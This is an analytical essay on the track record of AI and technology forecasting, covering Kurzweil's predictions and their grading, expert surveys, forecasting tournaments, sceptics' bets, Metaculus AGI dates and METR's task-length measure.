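$$\log_{10} C = 6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100} - 11$$

Kurzweil's curve gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and $5 \times 10^{16}$ in 2025. He put the brain at $2 \times 10^{16}$, so he expected $1,000 of hardware to match it in about 2023. The RTX 5090, the graphics card that met Moravec's forecast for a $1,000 machine, performs about 1/500 as many ordinary operations per second as the curve gives for 2025. Kurzweil meant to count the simpler calculations that neural networks use, and Nvidia advertises about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ of the card's simplest operations per second, which is still only 1/15 of the curve's figure. On this generous count, price-performance doubled about every 1.2 years between 2000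 and 2025. That is the curve's rate for 2000, so growth remained fast but did not accelerate as the curve predicted.

His broader claims are harder to test. He wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Nobody has a unit for measuring such progress. He also applied his law of accelerating returns to biological evolution. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, objected that small accidents could have changed the timing of that history. A meteor might have delayed complex life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and suggested reading it as a literary device. They rated it much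 more highly as a description of recent computing, where the data are good and Kurzweil was an expert.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil presents the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. A curve fitted to 49 calculating machines cannot prove that, even if it fits perfectly.

### From computing to lifespan

In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology. By *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he had restricted it to information technologies. He explained that although razors had gone from one blade to four, nobody should expect eight, because razors were "not (yet) an information technology." He considered medicine an information technology because biologists could now read the genome, and the cost of reading each letter had halved every year since 1990. In *Reinventing humanity* he expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic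 revolution by 2020.

The 2001 essay contains his boldest forecast of this kind. He wrote that life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now rising by almost half a year every year. He predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually, so someone who kept up with this trend would never run out of expected years.

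Kurzweil's starting figure for the annual rise in life expectancy was already too high. Dan Luu points out that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people can live.

American life expectancy at birth then rose from about 77 years in 2001 to 78.7 in 2011, a gain of less than 0.2 years per year. It fell during the pandemic and was 78.4 in 2023. Kurzweil has said that he meant a person's remaining years, but his prediction was no more accurate by that measure. An American aged 65 could expect another 17.6 years in 2000, 19.1 in 2010 and 19.5 in 2023.

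Exponential progress in medicine would not have been enough either. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by a fraction $r$ each year, people reach any given level of risk later, by about

$$\frac{8r}{\ln 2}$$

years for each year that passes. A constant exponential fall in death rates therefore adds to lifespan in a straight line. American death rates, adjusted for age, fell by about 1.4% a year between 2001 and 2011, which gives a gain of 0.16 years a year, close to what happened. Gaining a full year every year requires death rates to fall by more than 8% a year, about six times as fast, and to keep falling at that rate.

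Kurzweil has repeated his forecast with a later date. Computerworld's *Human race on the verge of a massive upgrade* reports a talk in which he expected the change "within a decade and a half". In 2001 he expected it in 2011, ten years away, but by 2016 he expected it in 2029, thirteen years away.

### Six gradings

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 twice. Early in 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. In a longer review published that October, he counted 147 predictions from the same book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups, 127 predictions in all, to get his well-known figure of 86%.

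Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the database of AI predictions, wanted independent graders. He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers. Each received the statements in random order, so that nobody could choose which ones to rate, and rated at least ten as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One volunteer rated all 172. Malo Bourgon organized a second group through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Armstrong gives both sets of results in *Assessing Kurzweil*, but trusts the second less because nobody had randomized the statements.

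In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers returned 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The table counts "essentially correct" and "weakly true" as true.

| Grader | Predictions for | Statements | True | Undecided or partly true | False |
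|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Luu | Various years | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given | Not given |

Luu graded a different set of predictions, the Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, had cited in support of the 86%. Luu's 7% therefore can't be compared directly with the other figures.

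### Why the scores differ so much

Leniency about dates explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for his own predictions and the score Armstrong's volunteers gave them. Like Kurzweil, the volunteers forgave short delays, because Armstrong told them to accept a 2009 prediction if it had come true by 2011. Without the 12 predictions Kurzweil rated "essentially correct", his score would still be 78%, far above the volunteers' 42%.

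Most of the disagreement is about what Kurzweil's words meant. He predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewelry, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He also predicted displays that project images straight into the eye, and defended this by saying that some existed and that he had never claimed they would be common.

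That defense doesn't work for three-dimensional chips, because Kurzweil had said they would be in common use. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, cites a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015, six years after the deadline. Rennie also examined Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If smartphones fulfilled that prediction, it had already come true when he made it, since people in the audience could have had one in their pocket.

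Graders also gave different amounts of partial credit. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong graded ten random predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same predictions, but required every part to be right, counted only 10 to 20% as true. Long predictions are much less likely to pass under this rule. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 42% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 7%.

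Splitting predictions into parts causes the opposite problem. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast scored 50% even though its only interesting claim had failed.

Easy predictions raise the score in the same way. Armstrong told the 2020 volunteers to ignore difficulty, and the prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Even the celebrated forecast of the internet in Kurzweil's 1990 book was less original than it sounds. IEEE Spectrum notes that by 1987 the French were using almost three million government-issued terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

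Correlation between predictions can raise or lower a forecaster's score. Five of Kurzweil's statements were rated simply false by every volunteer who assessed them in 2020. All five were about lifelike virtual presence, such as three-dimensional phone calls and a fully convincing sense of touch, so one mistake about virtual reality counted against him at least five times. His successes overlap too, since many of them needed only cheaper and smaller electronics.

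The volunteers, mostly LessWrong readers, may also have made errors, as some may not have known which products existed. Ratings of a typical 2019 statement differed from their average by about one step on the five-step scale, so no single figure for Kurzweil's accuracy is very precise. But ignorance of new products would have to be extreme to explain the gap of 44 percentage points between his score and theirs.

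Armstrong and his co-authors thought 42% was impressive for predictions this specific, and concluded that Kurzweil's model of computing deserved more trust than his judgment of his own work. The second conclusion is better supported, because Kurzweil counted almost all his misses as hits, which left him no way to learn from them. The first is harder to assess because nobody knows what an informed person in 1999 would have scored on the same statements. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration.

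### The defense that he is late, not wrong

Kurzweil's supporters often argue that his predictions are correct except for their dates. He has made a similar argument, saying that several predictions critics had marked false were only a few years away.

Language technology is the best evidence for it. Kurzweil expected translating telephones to be commonly used by 2009. He conceded that nobody could buy one in June of that year but pointed to apps released by its end, though few people used these early products. Good translation during ordinary phone calls reached popular smartphones only in 2024, fifteen years late. In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that speech recognition, live captions and translation in conversation had all become practical in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also correctly predicted that neural networks would be widely used by 2019. The commenter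 doubted that anyone could have made these forecasts by extrapolating from the performance of 1999 programs, and thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology.

This success counts against the criticism that he only extrapolates hardware. But a technology can arrive without people using it as he predicted. He expected most text in 2009 to be dictated, and students to work mainly by voice and stylus. Most people still type, even though speech recognition is now excellent.

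Other predictions were wrong about the technology. Kurzweil expected chips to be made from lattices of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon. Genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, never became as important as he expected. His forecast that most meetings would be remote came true in 2020, but because of a pandemic.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true on time. In the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

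The defense works poorly as a general rule because most of Kurzweil's predictions describe inventions, which rarely disappear once they exist. His score will therefore rise as long as technology advances, as would the score of anyone who predicted many inventions and waited. Lateness also matters by his own standard. He took up forecasting because inventors fail when they misjudge timing, and a company that launched translating phones in 2009 on his advice would probably have gone bankrupt long before the market arrived.

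The kind of lateness also matters. If Kurzweil is always ten years late, his 1999 predictions for 2019 should mostly be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039. A reader of the 2020 results gave the first possibility 15% and the second 25%, leaving 60% for neither. A 1999 forecast for 2029 would come true in 2039 under the first rule and in 2059 under the second.

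### Paul Allen's objection

Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029. His argument starts from computers matching the brain's processing power, but he knew they would also need the right software. He preferred to get that software by copying the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially, and he thought that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could map the brain from the inside.

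In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. They argued that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding. Faster computers would not produce human-level intelligence without much better software, they wrote, and that software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They argued that such understanding does not grow exponentially because the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more complicated it turns out to be, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They added that AI programs had always been brittle and unable to generalize outside their specialty.

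Kurzweil replied that software was improving exponentially too. He said that on one planning problem, better algorithms had produced a 43,000-fold speedup in 15 years, compared with a thousandfold speedup from better processors. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million, and roughly half of that describes the brain. A design that fits into 25 million bytes must repeat the same patterns many times.

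The genome argument limits how long the brain's design can be, but even a short design, like a short program, can be hard to understand. A newborn's brain also needs years of experience to develop. Allen and Greaves had the better case on this point, and nobody has reverse-engineered the brain since.

Their conclusion has still held up poorly, because developers found a way around the brake. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, producing programs that can write, translate and program without anyone having a complete theory of thought. Kurzweil had mentioned something close to this in 2001, when he expected that computers would understand what they read by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. But this was one of several routes he described, and he considered copying the brain the most compelling. If human-level AI arrives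 by 2029, he will have predicted the date correctly despite being mostly wrong about the method.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet about the date with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor bets that by 2029 no computer "will have passed the Turing Test", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Kurzweil bets that one will. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

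The wager's rules make its Turing test much harder than most public demonstrations. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leaves the detailed procedure to a committee. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person. He doubted that one would, mainly because people learn mostly from living in a body among other people and only partly from books. Kurzweil, in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called this Kapor's most compelling point but answered that machines could learn by talking to people and watching them over the web. He admitted that a machine would have to invent a life story,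 and that a false history is harder to defend under questioning than a true one.

Kurzweil does not accept every claim that would support his prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a teenage boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil talked to the chatbot, published the transcript and rejected the claim. He expected many more dubious claims before a real success.

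The bet is still open as of October 2026. Chatbots can easily pass for people in short conversations, but the bet requires them to do so for two hours with a suspicious judge. In October 2025, the 525 people who had answered Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass this version in time. A prediction market on Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at only 60% in July 2025. The two forecasts come from different dates and different forecasters. Their wording also differs, because the market pays out only if the foundation that runs the bet declares Kurzweil the winner.

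Kurzweil has kept his predicted date for AGI, although he has changed his date for longer lives. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a 2026 newsletter by Diamandis, still gives 2029 as the date for AGI and 86% as Kurzweil's accuracy. Winning the bet would not settle whether AGI had arrived, because the test measures conversation. In The Batch's *Issue 334* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that compares computers with skilled professionals.

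Losing the bet would not settle the matter for Kurzweil either. A commenter on *AGI When?*, another prediction market, argued that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. Others on that market thought judges might spot a machine because it knew too much. Either man could also concede.

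## Surveys, tournaments and sceptics since 2016

Kurzweil's critics mostly complained that he expected too much too soon. Since 2016, many AI researchers and experienced forecasters have made more cautious predictions. Their record is easier to judge than his because they often gave probabilities and agreed in advance on how to grade the results. Many of the advances they forecast came sooner than they predicted.

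### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who explains her methods in its *FAQ*. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, she surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Each time she asked when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". She also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The table combines figures from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) and Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

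| Survey | Respondents | Even chance, every task | Even chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 and 2022 surveys are the easiest to compare because both went to authors at the same two conferences and almost all of the questions were identical, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between them, but it came twelve years closer in the 2023 survey, the first after the release of ChatGPT. That survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered six conferences and journals, so the wider sample may explain part of the change.

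Grace's team published its latest results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and removed the people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when the team published them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences Grace samples from.

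In 2016, respondents expected to wait 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), slightly less than the 50 in Michie's 1972 poll. By the end of 2024, they expected to wait 18 years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 come from researchers moving their predicted date earlier.

### How wording and statistics change the date

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 to 105 years after they could beat people at every task. This gap is hard to defend because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

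*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have thought of it that way, but the survey told them to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Alexander argues more convincingly that many of these researchers had spent their careers on problems like computer vision or robot arms and had never formed a clear view about human-level AI. They came up with an answer on the spot, so a small change in wording could have a large effect.

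He found similar inconsistencies in answers about narrower abilities. When Grace asked researchers for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, they said about 2020. When asked instead for the chance that this would happen by 2026, they also said 50%.

The headline dates also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If they average the curves and 40% of respondents see almost no chance of HLMI this century, the average reaches 50% only when the other 60% have reached 83%, although the typical respondent passes 50% much earlier.

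This is probably why *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists a median answer of 100 years for full automation, while the combined curve from the same survey gives 122. Such choices make any single date from these surveys unreliable. The change between surveys is better evidence, and both dates have moved closer since 2022.

### How the 2016 milestone dates turned out

Nobody can grade the HLMI forecasts yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and Alexander graded those forecasts in 2023. AI had reached six of the milestones earlier than the median forecast, including simple Python programming and transcribing accented speech. It reached two others, writing high school history essays and playing professional-level poker, in exactly the predicted year.

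Alexander counts another six as late in his text, though the dates in his table suggest eight. Five of these still hadn't happened, including folding laundry as well as the best humans and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. He was amazed by how accurate the researchers had been. But the counts are rough, because deciding when AI first achieved something takes judgment. In another table, he marks the speech milestone as not yet achieved.

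The 2022 respondents answered the same questions much less accurately. Nine milestones came earlier than they predicted and none came late. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when the survey took place. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

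Alexander suspects that people choose a comfortable distance into the future, whatever the current year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date of the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always named the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept to the 2016 dates. Picking a comfortable distance can look like skill for a while and then fail badly when progress speeds up. The researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

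The forecasts with the most distant dates have since proved the least accurate. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The 2016 forecast was 26 years too late, and the 2022 respondents, who had said 2027, were much closer.

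Even the December 2024 respondents seem to have been far too cautious about mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven. Mathematicians have not formally validated the result, and doing so could take several years.

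### Contests with prizes and fixed questions

A survey respondent may spend only a minute on each question. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tried to get more careful forecasts by offering prize money to forecasters on the site Hypermind. They predicted scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The benchmarks included MATH, a collection of problems from high school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

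The best program had solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and the median forecast was 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The result was 50.3%, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Google announced the MATH result on the day the contest closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the MATH forecast look much more accurate. However, progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a test of how well image programs cope with deliberately altered pictures.

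Todd, who made similar mistakes in his own forecasts, points out that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A low score can therefore rise very quickly. One way to allow for this is to use the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score. The forecast for MATH implied that the odds would double once in less than a year:

$$\frac{0.127/0.873}{0.069/0.931} \approx 2$$

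Replacing 12.7% with the actual 50.3% gives about 14, or almost four doublings. The forecasters therefore badly misjudged the pace, even allowing for the shape of the curve.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger contest, the AI Progress Tournament on Metaculus. Of its 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each result fell within the predicted range. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, about half of the results should fall above the median forecast, a tenth above the 90th percentile, and so on.

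The forecasts showed no bias across all questions combined because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that error could have been due to chance.

Some of these questions had little to do with AI, such as the computing question on the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. Overall accuracy was also poor. On Metaculus's scoring scale, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The tournament averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Almost a third of the forecasts did worse than the even spread.

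The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether expertise improves forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade each other. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI results that had occurred by the summer of 2025. QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

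| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the Olympiad in July 2025, which met the standard for gold. If a forecast gives an event a 2.3% chance and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

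The four misses in the same direction are still weaker evidence than they seem, because better reasoning by language models raised all four results. However, the specialists gave the outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Knowing the subject seems to have helped them, as it helped Tetlock's nuclear specialists.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, forecasters knew they had underestimated benchmark progress. That year the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the survey and noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies.

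The panel's forecasts also soon proved too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference, but both figures are far above the forecast for 2026.

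In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

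The same experts still put AGI decades away. Their median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), and the later dates they gave suggest that the chance passes 50% in about 2057.

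The definition is also demanding. An AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. It could excel at every programming and mathematics benchmark long before it met this definition.

The panel's expectations of AI's overall effects changed little. In mid-2025, the experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at 7.86 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Nine months later, the same experts rated it 8.06. They may have been slow to revise their views, or they may have thought benchmark results revealed little about the wider economy.

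The Forecasting Research Institute corrected one of its early results. It had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events, but first presented the answers as the probability of each. The two can differ greatly. For example, someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect 10% of the panel to choose "rapid". A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the error and thanks the institute for revising its report.

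Some forecasters in this period were too optimistic about benchmarks. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who had written the Bio Anchors report, used a public survey to predict AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the results of a similar survey by the AI Digest. Cotra later reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. Her record is a reason not to raise every new benchmark forecast to make up for past underestimates.

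### Two sceptics who gave dates

Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics who put dates on their predictions. He used to direct MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year.

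Brooks's strongest predictions were about cars. Ford was then planning a commercial driverless service by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Brooks thought driverless taxis would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025. At the end of 2024, Waymo, the leading company, offered rides to the public in three cities. Ford had abandoned its plan, and Tesla had no driverless taxis in service.

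One of Brooks's forecasts about cars was too pessimistic. He expected that no major city would have a driverless service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened roughly such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, eight years before his earliest date, though Brooks stresses that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck.

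Brooks misjudged deep learning, the main method in AI research, which uses neural networks with many layers. He expected the popular press to report by 2020 that its era was over. He also expected researchers to agree, between 2023 and 2027, on the next big thing beyond it. Large language models fit the timing of the second forecast very well, but they are a form of deep learning.

A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year fails only if it happens before that year, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by always answering 2100. Brooks's correct forecasts about cars deserve more credit than such answers would, because well-informed companies were investing billions of dollars on the assumption that he was wrong.

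The economist Bryan Caplan, who had a perfect record in Luu's grading, made a bolder bet. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT an exam from his labor economics course, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, $500 at even odds that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

GPT-4 came out that March and scored 73 on the same exam, an A. Caplan worried that it might have been trained on the answers, so he gave it a new exam, and it got another A. He wrote that "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf," although the bet had almost six years left.

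Caplan's usual caution is often a good baseline, but here he relied on one program's grade on one day, which was not enough to judge how fast the programs were improving. Other sceptics have since made similar mistakes. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

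### Benchmarks and deployment

Brooks did well on cars partly because he was forecasting deployment, the use of a technology in ordinary life, which people have often expected too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals now use AI to help read scans, but they still employ and train radiologists.

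AI Forecast Ledger has settled five predictions and judged four of them failures, including Hinton's. Two of the other failures also concerned work. They predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. Still, the successful forecast concerned a fixed set of problems with an official marking scheme, while most of the failures concerned jobs.

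A benchmark leaves out much of what makes a job hard to automate. Solving 90% of test problems is an excellent score, but a car that handles only 90% of junctions safely is too dangerous to use. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses. Employers also need time to reorganize work around a new tool, and regulators may have to approve it first.

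But forecasters have also underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Predictions that AI would soon replace whole occupations, however, were premature, and most panelists correctly expected little effect on total employment or economic growth by 2026.

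### Metaculus's dates for general AI

Metaculus has run two popular questions on general AI for years. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", requires a single system that can do well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. The harder one also requires abilities such as assembling a complicated model from a kit.

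Alexander followed the easier question up to 2023. Its forecast date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It fell sharply in April 2022, when Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model whose main advance was its larger size. Several forecasters said the paper had only confirmed a trend they already suspected. The date barely moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

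Metaculus has some skill at forecasting AI. In one comparison that Alexander cites, its forecasts on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI beat a baseline that used only how often similar events had happened. Its advantage over the baseline was about 70% as large on these questions as on all questions. But most of the AI questions resolved within a few years, so the result is weak evidence of skill at forecasting much later dates.

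The forecast date for weakly general AI has since moved later again, even though AI systems were passing benchmarks years earlier than forecast. In 2025 the date was around 2027, but in July 2026 Metaculus listed August 2028, and October 2032 for the harder question. One possible reason is that a single system has to pass every part of the test, including a long, adversarial Turing test that companies have little reason to arrange. The date may therefore partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to run the test.

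## Task-length trends and the AI 2027 scenario

Most benchmarks stop being informative once AI systems solve nearly all the problems. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, so it has no fixed maximum score, and it has become one of the trends AI forecasters rely on most. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, is based on forecasts of this kind. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027.

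### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and records their times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempt every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

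For each AI system, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. In a post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of completing a task that takes people a time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is 1/2, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

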